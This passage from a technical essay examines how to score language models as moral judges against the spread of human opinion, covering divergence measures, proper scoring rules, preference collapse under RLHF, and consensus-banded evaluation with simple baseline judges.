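| Kullback–Leibler, people first | infinite | 0.0150 | infinite |

The new version is slightly better on the first two measures and much worse on the other three. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence triples, but the mean of its square root falls. This happens because halving a small gap halves the absolute difference but cuts the Jensen–Shannon divergence to about a quarter. Many small gaps therefore add up to very little divergence, and a few large gaps dominate the mean. Taking the square root of each case's divergence before averaging makes small gaps count roughly in proportion to their size.

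If the divergence is computed with the people's distribution first, a single abandoned minority answer makes the whole average infinite, so the average is the same for a judge that dropped one answer and a judge that dropped a hundred. The usual repair is to replace zero with a small probability, but the result then depends on the probability chosen. On the 70/30 case, the divergence is 0.78 nats if the judge's share of minority answers is set to 1%, and 1.46 nats if it is set to 0.1%. A zero may also be an accident of sampling. A judge that gives the minority's answer 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of never giving it in ten runs.

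Real models turn a split among people into near-certainty, as in the self-driving car dilemmas mentioned earlier. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, measured each preference in such dilemmas by how much a feature changed a character's chance of being spared. For sparing humans over animals, and for sparing the larger group, the change was 0.6 for people and above 0.9 for GPT-4 models. If each dilemma sets humans against animals, people would split 80/20 and the models would be more lopsided than 95/5. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, but the tendency persists. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, describes a Penn State study in which leading models chose between transplant patients and showed little of the indecision that people express.

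The measured gap between a model's answers and people's also depends on how researchers question the model. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 short scenarios on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. They tried several ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model, including asking for a rating 500 times and counting the answers, and asking once what share of people would choose each rating. They compared the model and human distributions by total variation distance, which, when there are only two answers, equals the absolute difference between the shares choosing either one. For GPT-5, the average distance from the human ratings was 0.54 with repeated questions and 0.27 with the direct estimate.

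So a mean divergence can halve because researchers asked the same model a different question. The drift in the example above would change it far less, so scores from different methods are useless for comparing versions. The lower figure also measures how well the model can estimate people's judgments when asked to. A user who asks whether an act is wrong will still get an answer from the narrower distribution.

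### Why correlations look so high

Many studies collect ratings on a scale instead of verdicts, average the human ratings of each act, and report the correlation between those averages and the model's ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

The best-known figure is the correlation of 0.95 that Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) found between GPT-3.5's ratings and the average human ratings in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They used 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* took a similar correlation, of over 0.93, to mean that human and AI moral evaluations were "almost identical".

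The researchers were more careful, calling their finding an anecdote and noting that language models tend to reduce a range of judgments to one opinion. They also described disagreements between GPT-3.5 and people over cases where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study in *Scientific Reports*, led by Matthew Grizzard. His team compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The models were GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 study. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral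 acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also gave many situations identical scores. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

Both results can be true because obvious cases make a high correlation easy to get. Suppose people's average rating is +3 on 450 good acts, −3 on 450 bad acts and 0 on 100 contested acts. A judge that gives exactly these ratings has a correlation of 1 with the averages. Now suppose it starts to rate half of the contested acts +3 and the other half −3. Its ratings now differ from people's average by three points on every contested act, but the correlation only falls to √0.9, or about 0.95.

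Published ratings show how strong this effect can be. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings of 30 of the 464 scenarios from people and four models. On the original wordings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.99 with the human averages. But all 30 scenarios were obvious, and no human average fell between −1.96 and +2.40. A judge that gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have correlated at 0.99.

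Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the ratings are. If a judge doubled every rating's distance from neutral, its correlation with people's ratings would stay the same. In Schröder and colleagues' published ratings, GPT-4o-mini was further from neutral than the human average on 29 of the 30 original scenarios, and the average gap was 0.9 points. People rated the execution of surrendering enemy troops −2.49 on average, but their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.37. GPT-4o-mini rated it −4 in all ten runs.

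Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario so that its meaning changed. Correlations with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.46–0.64. People disapproved of setting traps for stray cats but mildly approved of setting them for rats, while GPT-4o-mini rated both wrong. It also rated a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to release wrongfully convicted prisoners.

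The correlation would have dropped even if the errors had stayed the same size, because the human averages lay much closer together on the reworded scenarios (a standard deviation of about 1.3) than on the originals (2.9). But the errors also grew, with GPT-4o-mini's average gap rising from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

Dillion and colleagues (2026) dispute what this test measured, because some of the new scenarios made little sense ("Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten"). People found them more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. After the researchers accounted for both, the models' errors were no longer significantly larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. The researchers also tested 72 clearer rewordings of their own, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95.

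The researchers' objection to the kitten is fair, but adjusting for disagreement also removes part of the effect that matters for a moral judge. Across the four models they tested, errors were larger on scenarios where people's ratings varied more, even after they accounted for confusion. They acknowledge that disagreement reflects both noise in the human averages and real moral dispute, and that a model's difficulty with such scenarios is itself a limitation.

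Similar caution applies to Grizzard's 52 gaps. With hundreds of raters, even a small gap will be statistically significant. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human raters into two halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario, and that difference was significant every time. A count of significant gaps therefore means little without their sizes. The tendency to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse is harder to attribute to noise, because random errors would not follow that pattern.

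Models with nearly equal correlations can have errors of different sizes. On the 72 original scenarios in the 2026 study, the correlation was 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, but GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.90 and Qwen's was 0.53. Choosing between them by correlation would mean picking the one with the larger errors. *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, proposes two separate scores. One measures whether a judge weighs the same moral dimensions as people do, and the other measures how far the strength of its responses differs from theirs. In tests of 40 language models on hate speech, the two scores were less closely linked among the models than among human raters, so a good result on one was weaker evidence of a good result on the other.

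A low correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. Dillion and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 to predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. Few of these questions have an obvious answer, and when the researchers compared each country's averages separately, the correlations were only 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1 had the higher correlation but also the larger mean squared error, 0.43 compared with 0.34.

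## How optimising an average rewards dropping minority positions

An average agreement score can cause judges to drop minority positions as well as hide that loss, because developers train judges to raise the score and use it to choose between them. A judge that stops giving minority answers usually scores higher, even if nobody wanted it to stop.

### Agreement and proportion

Suppose people split 70/30 on a case, and a researcher scores the judge by picking a rater at random and checking whether their verdicts match. If the judge answers in the same proportions as people, the judge and the rater both give the majority's verdict 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both give the minority's verdict 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with the rater 70% of the time.

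The same holds for any uneven split. If a share *p* of people hold the majority view and the judge gives that view with probability *q*, then

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

Whenever *p* is above 0.5, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so each increase in *q* raises agreement. Agreement is therefore highest at *q* = 1 rather than at *q* = *p*. With more than two verdicts, agreement is still highest when the judge puts all its probability on the most common one.

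A judge that moves from proportional answers to always giving the majority's verdict gains (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is 12 points on a 70/30 case and 8 points on both a 60/40 case and a 90/10 case. Dropping a view held by 40% of people therefore raises the score as much as dropping one held by 10%. In the earlier test of 1,000 cases, making this change on the 100 contested ones would add 1.2 points to the average. Scoring against majority labels strengthens the incentive. On 70/30 cases, a judge that gives one proportional answer per case matches a correct label 70% of the time, while one that always sides with the majority matches it every time.

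The mean absolute difference can have the same fault when there are few raters. Measured against the whole population's answers, it is smallest at *q* = *p*. But researchers only have a panel's answers, and the expected difference from those is smallest when the judge's share matches the median share across such panels. On an 80/20 case, three raters all give the majority's verdict 51% of the time (0.8³), so the median share is 100% and the judge does best by never giving the minority's answer. With ten raters per case, the judge does best this way only when the minority is below about 7%, and with 32 raters only when it is below about 2%.

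If a judge knows nothing about a person, the majority's verdict is the best guess at that person's view. But a judge that gives everyone the majority verdict on every case can end up fully matching very few people. If ten cases each split people 60/40 and their views on one case don't predict their views on another, only 0.6% of people hold the majority view on all ten. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly objects that training on averaged preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist.

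### Scores that reward the true proportions

A **proper scoring rule** gives a judge the best expected score when it reports the true distribution of answers. The two best-known examples score the probability *q* that a judge gives to a verdict.

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between *q*, the probability the judge gives a verdict, and a rater's response, counted as 1 if the rater gave that verdict and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the share of raters who give that verdict. The first term depends only on how divided the raters are, so the judge can't change it. The second term is smallest when *q* = *p*.

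The **log score** is −ln of the probability the judge gave to the rater's actual verdict. Its expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Setting the slope to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), so again *q* = *p*.

On the 70/30 case, agreement improves as the judge becomes more one-sided, while both proper scores get worse:

| Probability the judge gives to the majority's verdict | Expected agreement (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
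|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.660 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.696 | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.300 | infinite |

The log score penalises certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 90% to 99% worsens the judge's Brier score by 0.04 and its log score by 0.62.

As with calibration, one randomly chosen rater's answer per case is enough for these scores, but a majority vote is not.

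The judge's probabilities also have to be measured well. If a researcher estimates them by asking the judge ten times and counting its answers, the Brier score is best when the judge gives the majority's answer about 72% of the time, because inconsistent answers add noise to the estimate. With two answers the best share is 90%, and with one it is 100%, because the Brier score then only counts disagreements.

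Training a model on labelled examples usually means minimising the log score. Given enough data, a model trained on individual raters' answers would approach the proportions of those answers, and one trained on a single majority label per case would approach certainty. Tao and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted confidence to majority votes.

### How preference training amplifies a majority

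Most language models that people now ask for moral verdicts have also been trained on human preferences. The standard method is **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, which has three steps.

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number. The gap between two answers' rewards has to predict the share of people who prefer one to the other: share = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).
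3. Developers train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the old one's.

If 60% of people prefer one verdict, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this point the size of the majority is still on record, since a 99/1 split would give a gap of 4.6. The loss happens in the third step, where the model maximises

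expected reward − (1/strength) × divergence from the starting model

The **optimisation strength** sets how much the reward counts compared with the penalty. The best solution is

new odds of the majority's verdict = starting odds × 1.5^strength

The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's verdict if it started at even odds.

| Split among people | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
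|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for RLHF and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The paper reports that developers typically choose penalties equivalent to a strength between 10 and 100.

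Expected reward, like expected agreement, rises steadily as the model gives the majority's verdict more often, and only the penalty limits how far the model moves toward that verdict. Without a penalty, the model ends up always giving the majority's answer, even when the split is 51/49, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. This is usually called preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states it as a theorem: the model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

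The result also depends on how often the model gives the majority's verdict at the start. On a 60/40 case, a model that starts at 80% rises to 86% at strength 1, so strength 1 reproduces people's proportions only if the model starts at 50%. At strength 10, even a model that starts at 20% rises to 94%.

The formula assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that the model can set its answers to each prompt independently. It also assumes that the two answers differ only in their verdict, whereas real raters may prefer an answer because it is clearer or kinder. Scaling up all the rewards has the same effect as raising the strength, so the numbers in the table show which way training pushes and how quickly the push can grow, but they are not forecasts for any particular model.

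Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that rewards variety. When the variety part has a weight of 1, the trained model matches people's proportions, apart from some remaining influence of the starting model. They prove that the objective is then a proper scoring rule weighted by the starting model. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, however, the best weight was between the standard one and 1, because answer quality fell as variety increased.

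One proposed explanation is noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset studied, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to chance. Amplifying the majority view removes raters' mistakes, as a majority vote does, but it also removes minority views that people hold consistently, because the reward gap does not reflect why raters disagreed.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

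The formula concerns what a model says when nobody tells it which view to take. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether one-sided training also damages a model's ability to take the other side on request. They call the narrowing of a model's ordinary answers to one perspective **default collapse**, and a model's ability to follow a different perspective when instructed **steerability**.

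Dierking and colleagues worked with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They considered moral-judgment datasets but rejected most, because benchmarks such as ETHICS test whether a model matches a consensus.

The researchers trained two copies of each model for each of six values, one towards each end of the value, which made 12 training runs per model. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family. They counted a question as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer under instructions for each end. They also tested recognition by describing one end and asking the model which answer expressed it.

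The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta. It was trained on one correct answer per question. The last row comes from a separate test in which the model answered in its own words. Another language model rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support for the requested view.

| Measure on questions kept for testing | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra recognition training |
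|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written support for the opposing side when instructed | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

The loss was almost as complete on work and family, which the model had never seen in training. But the last row shows that the multiple-choice result overstates the loss. A model that picked the trained answer under nearly any instruction could still write in favour of the opposing view, though less strongly than before.

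The recognition training in the last column used questions about which answer matches which view, with both sides represented. It restored steerability and mostly left the default in place, so a model can keep a strong default and still be steered to other views. But the recognition and steering questions had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with disagreement in the preference data. To simulate a population split 75/25, they labelled 75% of the training questions for one side and the rest for the other. At the highest strength they tried, the model chose the majority's side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With a 55/45 split, it chose the majority's side on 70%.

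The reward models account for most of this. With a 75/25 population, every reward model gave the higher reward to the majority's side on at least 90% of the test questions from the topics it had trained on. With a 55/45 population, they did so on about two-thirds of test questions, averaged over the published results, even though the majority had supplied only 55% of the labels. A view that was common across the training questions therefore received the higher reward on most individual questions. The reward gaps were much smaller than the formula predicts. For the 75/25 population, they were 0.03 to 0.26, while the formula gives ln 3, or about 1.1. The strengths in this experiment (5 to 1,000) therefore cannot be compared with those in the table above.

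The effect was weaker on survey questions that divide Americans. The researchers took 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views, and trained a model towards each group's answers. The share of answers matching the trained group reached 93%, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The untrained model was already hard to steer on these questions and gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of them.

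All of these experiments pushed a model towards one value at a time, whereas companies train on many objectives at once. Each setting was also trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

### Matching a set distribution of stances

Weakening all preference training would protect minority views, but it would also weaken the useful effects of that training. Dierking and colleagues instead add a second penalty to the objective. The developer chooses a target, such as 60% of answers taking one stance and 40% the other, and the model loses reward as its own mix moves away from it. (Max-min training, another alternative, optimises for the group that the model serves worst.)

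The best solution provably changes how often each stance appears but keeps the mix of answers within each stance the same as under RLHF. In the 60/40 case with even starting odds, ordinary RLHF at strength 10 gives the majority's verdict 98% of the time. Adding a stance penalty of weight 1 with a 60/40 target lowers this to 68%. Raising the strength without limit would bring it to 69%, compared with 100% under ordinary RLHF. The result stays above 60% because the majority's answer still earns a higher reward.

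The practical version, **stance-distribution matching**, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and to rate each answer's stance from 1 to 7. The researchers tested it in two runs, each rewarding one side of one value and setting a target distribution for another value. The rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of the model's default choices in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the value with a target, the model moved closer to the target in both runs but did not reach it, with divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

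The theory sets a target for each prompt, but the practical version pools answers over all relevant prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each would take many more answers. Pooling brings back the problem of averaging over cases. If people split evenly on each of 1,000 cases, a model could answer "acceptable" every time on 500 and "wrong" every time on the other 500. Its pooled answers would match the target, but it would give only one side's answer on each case.

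Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that a pooled target may be more natural, since the different perspectives need to appear across prompts. That is reasonable for a general value such as planning ahead, but less so for a moral judge, because a person who asks about mercy killing gains nothing if their side is represented only in answers about white lies. The two runs also do not show whether the method preserves steerability.

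### Reasoning models and rater disagreement

Many recent models have had further training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. This training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produces models that reason at length before answering. It might also make a model worse at estimating how people's views will divide, because each training problem has one right answer.

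*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model predicted what share of raters would give a certain label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. For each dataset, the study used a random sample of 1,000 items and a set of 200 items on which between a third and a half of raters held the minority view.

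The reasoning models won 62% of comparisons on the random samples but only 18% on the high-disagreement items when scored by absolute difference from the raters' shares. Other measures on the random samples gave mixed results. The reasoning models won 40% of comparisons on how well their predicted disagreement tracked real disagreement from item to item, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 36% on predicting the majority label. When the researchers asked for the most likely label ten times instead of asking for a share, the reasoning models won 62.5% of the majority-label comparisons.

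Reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. In 70% of comparisons, ordinary chat models did better on the high-disagreement items when they reasoned step by step before answering. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve the reasoning models' performance on these items. Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the two largest models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered raters' different backgrounds.

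A model can easily do well on the high-disagreement test without any insight into people. Every item has a split between 50/50 and 67/33, so a model that always predicted 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On average, both the reasoning models and the chat models were further off than that on all five datasets. The test therefore shows that the reasoning models predicted too much agreement on divided items, but it cannot show whether the models that did better could identify which items were divided.

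Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models to predict the raters' shares, using squared error, the same measure as the Brier score. On the three emotion tasks, the better small model was more accurate than the best large model at predicting which posts would divide raters. On chatbot preferences, one small model was off by only nine points on the high-disagreement items, but across the random sample its predictions were almost uncorrelated with how much raters disagreed (0.003). It had probably learned to predict values near the middle.

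These models all date from early 2025 or before, and they predicted raters' answers rather than giving their own verdicts. The results are a reason to test newer reasoning models on contested cases, but they don't show how those models behave.

### Choosing a judge by its score

A developer who does no training can still favour one-sided judges by comparing several and keeping the highest scorer. Suppose people split 70/30 on a fifth of the cases in a test. A judge that always sides with the majority on those cases scores 2.4 percentage points higher against randomly chosen raters than an otherwise identical judge that gives each answer as often as people do. If each judge answers once per case and is scored against labels that correctly record the majority view, the advantage is six points. Keeping the top scorer at every release therefore favours one-sided judges as training does, but more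 slowly.

Choosing a judge by agreement can also go wrong when a single rater would accept more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem for language models that grade other models' output. Many rating tasks force people to choose one answer even if they find several reasonable. People and models may have different habits for choosing among those answers, and an agreement score then counts that difference as an error.

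An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Of 100 cases, 60 have one reasonable verdict and 40 have two. When forced to choose one verdict on those 40, raters say "acceptable" 80% of the time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable verdicts on the 60 clear cases | 60 | 45 |
| Verdict on the 40 open cases | always "wrong" | always "acceptable" |
| Expected agreement with forced choices | 60 + 8 = 68% | 45 + 32 = 77% |
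| Verdicts that raters find reasonable | 100% | 85% |

A developer who looked only at forced-choice agreement would pick judge B, even though it makes 15 mistakes on cases with a clear answer and judge A makes none.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. They asked for every rating that a person would find reasonable, and used those sets of answers to choose a model. Models chosen by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse. Their method addresses cases where one person finds several ratings reasonable, whereas in the 70/30 split each person may be sure of one answer. Asking raters for every verdict they find reasonable would help to distinguish cases where most people accept both verdicts from more divisive ones where two camps each accept only their own.

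### Retraining on a model's own answers

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeating this makes a model lose the rare outputs in the tails of its distribution.

Rare answers disappear first because of sampling. Suppose a developer collects 100 answers from a judge on one case, trains the next version to reproduce their proportions exactly, and repeats the process with the new version. An answer that the judge gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch. The chance is 0.6% for an answer given 5% of the time, and practically zero for one given 30% of the time. Once an answer is absent from a batch, the next version never gives it, so it cannot appear in any later batch.

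Minority answers that are more common last longer, but they can still disappear. Their share rises and falls by chance from one round to the next until one answer has taken over completely. The probability that an answer takes over equals its starting share, so an answer that starts at 30% has a 70% chance of eventually disappearing.

Filtering makes the loss faster and more predictable. Developers often ask a model the same question several times and train it on the most common answer. If they take the majority of three answers in each round, a judge that starts by giving the majority's verdict 70% of the time gives it 78% of the time after one round, then 88%, 96% and 99.5% after the next three. Adding fresh human answers counteracts this loss. Without filtering, if people supply a fifth of the training answers in each round, the expected gap between how often the judge gives an answer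 and how often people give it shrinks by a fifth each time, and answers that had vanished return.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a related form of self-training on moral arguments. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each dilemma in a set taken from classic novels. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners.

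The model became more consistent after training. Swapping the order of the two options in ambiguous moral scenarios changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. The share of its replies to personal problems that gave indirect advice also fell, from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

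De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not compare the model's answers with the range of human answers, so the experiment cannot show whether minority views disappeared. After training, the model called slightly more of the ambiguous scenarios ambiguous (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so its firmer verdicts did not come from overlooking moral conflict. A developer who tracked only the steadiness of the verdicts would still have recorded an improvement, even though the model's accuracy on the fables fell.

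## Scoring by how far people agree

To find out whether a judge has stopped giving minority answers, a developer has to look at the cases where many people hold them. One way is to sort the cases by how far people agree and score each group separately.

1. Collect verdicts on each case from as many raters as possible and estimate its consensus level.
2. Sort the cases into bands, such as 0.5–0.6, 0.6–0.7 and so on up to 1.
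3. Score the judge within each band.
4. Publish each band's score with its cut-offs, its number of cases and the number of raters per case.

Readers need the counts because a score from 30 cases is much less reliable than one from 300, and small panels put many cases in the wrong band.

MoralChoice, a 2023 survey of 28 language models by Scherrer and colleagues, was an early version of this idea. It separated clear-cut scenarios, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian, from ambiguous ones. Most models picked the commonsense action in the clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But the researchers used only these two groups, based mainly on how they had constructed the scenarios, so the survey could not show how a model's answers compared with the split among people.

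### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Russo and colleagues made that comparison using five bands. They started with 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum, dated July to December 2024. They had a language model rewrite each post in neutral terms, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma. Each band contained 323 or 324 dilemmas.

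They scored each model by its gap, the absolute difference between its answers and people's. The three OpenAI models did best, with average gaps of about 0.25, while the other seven averaged between 0.29 and 0.34. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model lowered the gap to 0.22, but asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help.

The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and grew as consensus fell. It was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the mixture of models where people were split almost evenly. On these dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

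People and models also explained their verdicts, and the researchers sorted the values in those explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's, and nine of the ten were the same for both groups. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing is expected when one model writes 32 explanations and 32 different people write the others, but someone who asks a model for moral advice still gets the narrower range.

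### Two simple judges for comparison

Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high. Such results are usually read this way, but a gap between model and human judgments that widens as consensus falls is weak evidence that contested cases are harder for models, as two very simple judges show.

The first judge always gives the majority's verdict. If the consensus level is *c*, its gap is 1 − *c*, so the gap grows as consensus falls even though the judge does the same thing on every case. The second judge gives each verdict in half of its runs on every case. Its gap is *c* − 0.5, so it looks best where people are most divided. The table gives both gaps at the middle of each band. The last column shows the gap that sampling noise alone produces for a judge that gives each verdict in the same proportion as the population.

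| Consensus level | Always the majority's verdict | Always half and half | Proportional judge, 32 raters and 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Russo and colleagues' bands are equal in size, so if their dilemmas lie around the middle of each band, both simple judges would average 0.25. The best single models did about as well, and the other seven did worse.

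In the band where people split almost evenly, the OpenAI models had a gap of 0.34, smaller than the 0.45 of a judge that always sides with the majority. Their overall averages were between 0.23 and 0.25, so they must have averaged 0.20 to 0.23 on the other four bands, where the majority judge would average 0.20. These models therefore did better than that judge on the most contested dilemmas and no better on the rest. They still under-represented minority views, but their larger gap on contested dilemmas does not show that those dilemmas confused them.

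*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more one-sided answers. It gave 25 models 2,262 scenarios in which someone asks which of two actions to take, for example whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people chose an action in each scenario, and each model answered each one 20 times. The questions are about good advice, and only some are moral. Where people split evenly, many models had a gap close to 0.5, the score of any judge that always gives the same answer.

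Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared each model's answers across repeated runs, a measure that does not depend on the majority label. When people were evenly divided, a model's most common answer still made up more than 91% of its runs on average, compared with about 59% for a model choosing at random over 20 runs. Switching models would not have helped users much, because when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83% of the answers agreed at every level of human consensus.

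A score can include a baseline directly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of an even spread from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the probability evenly over all the answers scores 0. The best model scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. When people split evenly, the score's denominator is zero, so the researchers use its average over the whole dataset instead.

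Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions of people's answers on high-consensus questions but worsened them on divisive ones. Likewise, the majority judge scores better than the half-and-half judge when consensus is above 0.75 and worse when it is below. Training that only made answers more one-sided would therefore produce a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues attribute their result to a benefit from following instructions and an opposing loss from reduced variety. They also read probabilities directly from the models without this training but asked the trained ones to state percentages.

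The gap does not always grow as consensus falls. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions from 131 countries and counted a question as divided in a country if no answer had more than 60% support. A small open model, prompted only to answer as someone from the country, had an average Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers of 0.30 on divided questions and 0.35 on the others. A judge can get this result by spreading its answers widely whether or not people are divided, as the half-and-half judge does.

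Each band therefore needs both baselines. A judge can beat the majority judge on contested cases just by being vague, or the half-and-half judge on settled cases just by being one-sided. Beating both in every band is harder, because the judge has to vary its answers with how much people actually agree.

### Estimating the noise

Even an exactly proportional judge has a gap above zero, because the raters are a sample and so are the judge's runs. With *n* raters and *m* runs, the expected gap from noise is roughly

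0.8 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*))

This formula produced the last column of the table, with a small correction in the top band. Noise also makes the gap grow as consensus falls, because it is largest on contested cases. In the lowest band, a proportional judge would be hard to tell from one that tossed a coin for each answer. With 32 raters and 32 tosses, the coin-tossing judge's gap would be about 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the proportional judge.

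A large drift would still stand out. If a proportional judge switched to always giving the majority's verdict, its gap in the lowest band would rise from 0.10 to 0.45, while its gap in the top band would hardly change.

Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each run, the method draws a few values from those that people mention in dilemmas on the same topic, and the model then judges the dilemma using those values. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, which is about what a proportional judge would score from noise alone. On low-consensus dilemmas, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

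The 0.05 is surprisingly low, because 32 independent runs would miss the raters' recorded split by about 0.07 on average even if the model's underlying proportions matched it exactly. The figure needs checking before anyone treats it as a typical gap per dilemma. The values also came from explanations by the same people whose verdicts the researchers used for scoring, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

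Squaring the gaps makes the noise easier to remove. If *h* is the share of raters and *j* the share of runs that say "acceptable", the squared gap is too large on average by an amount that researchers can estimate as

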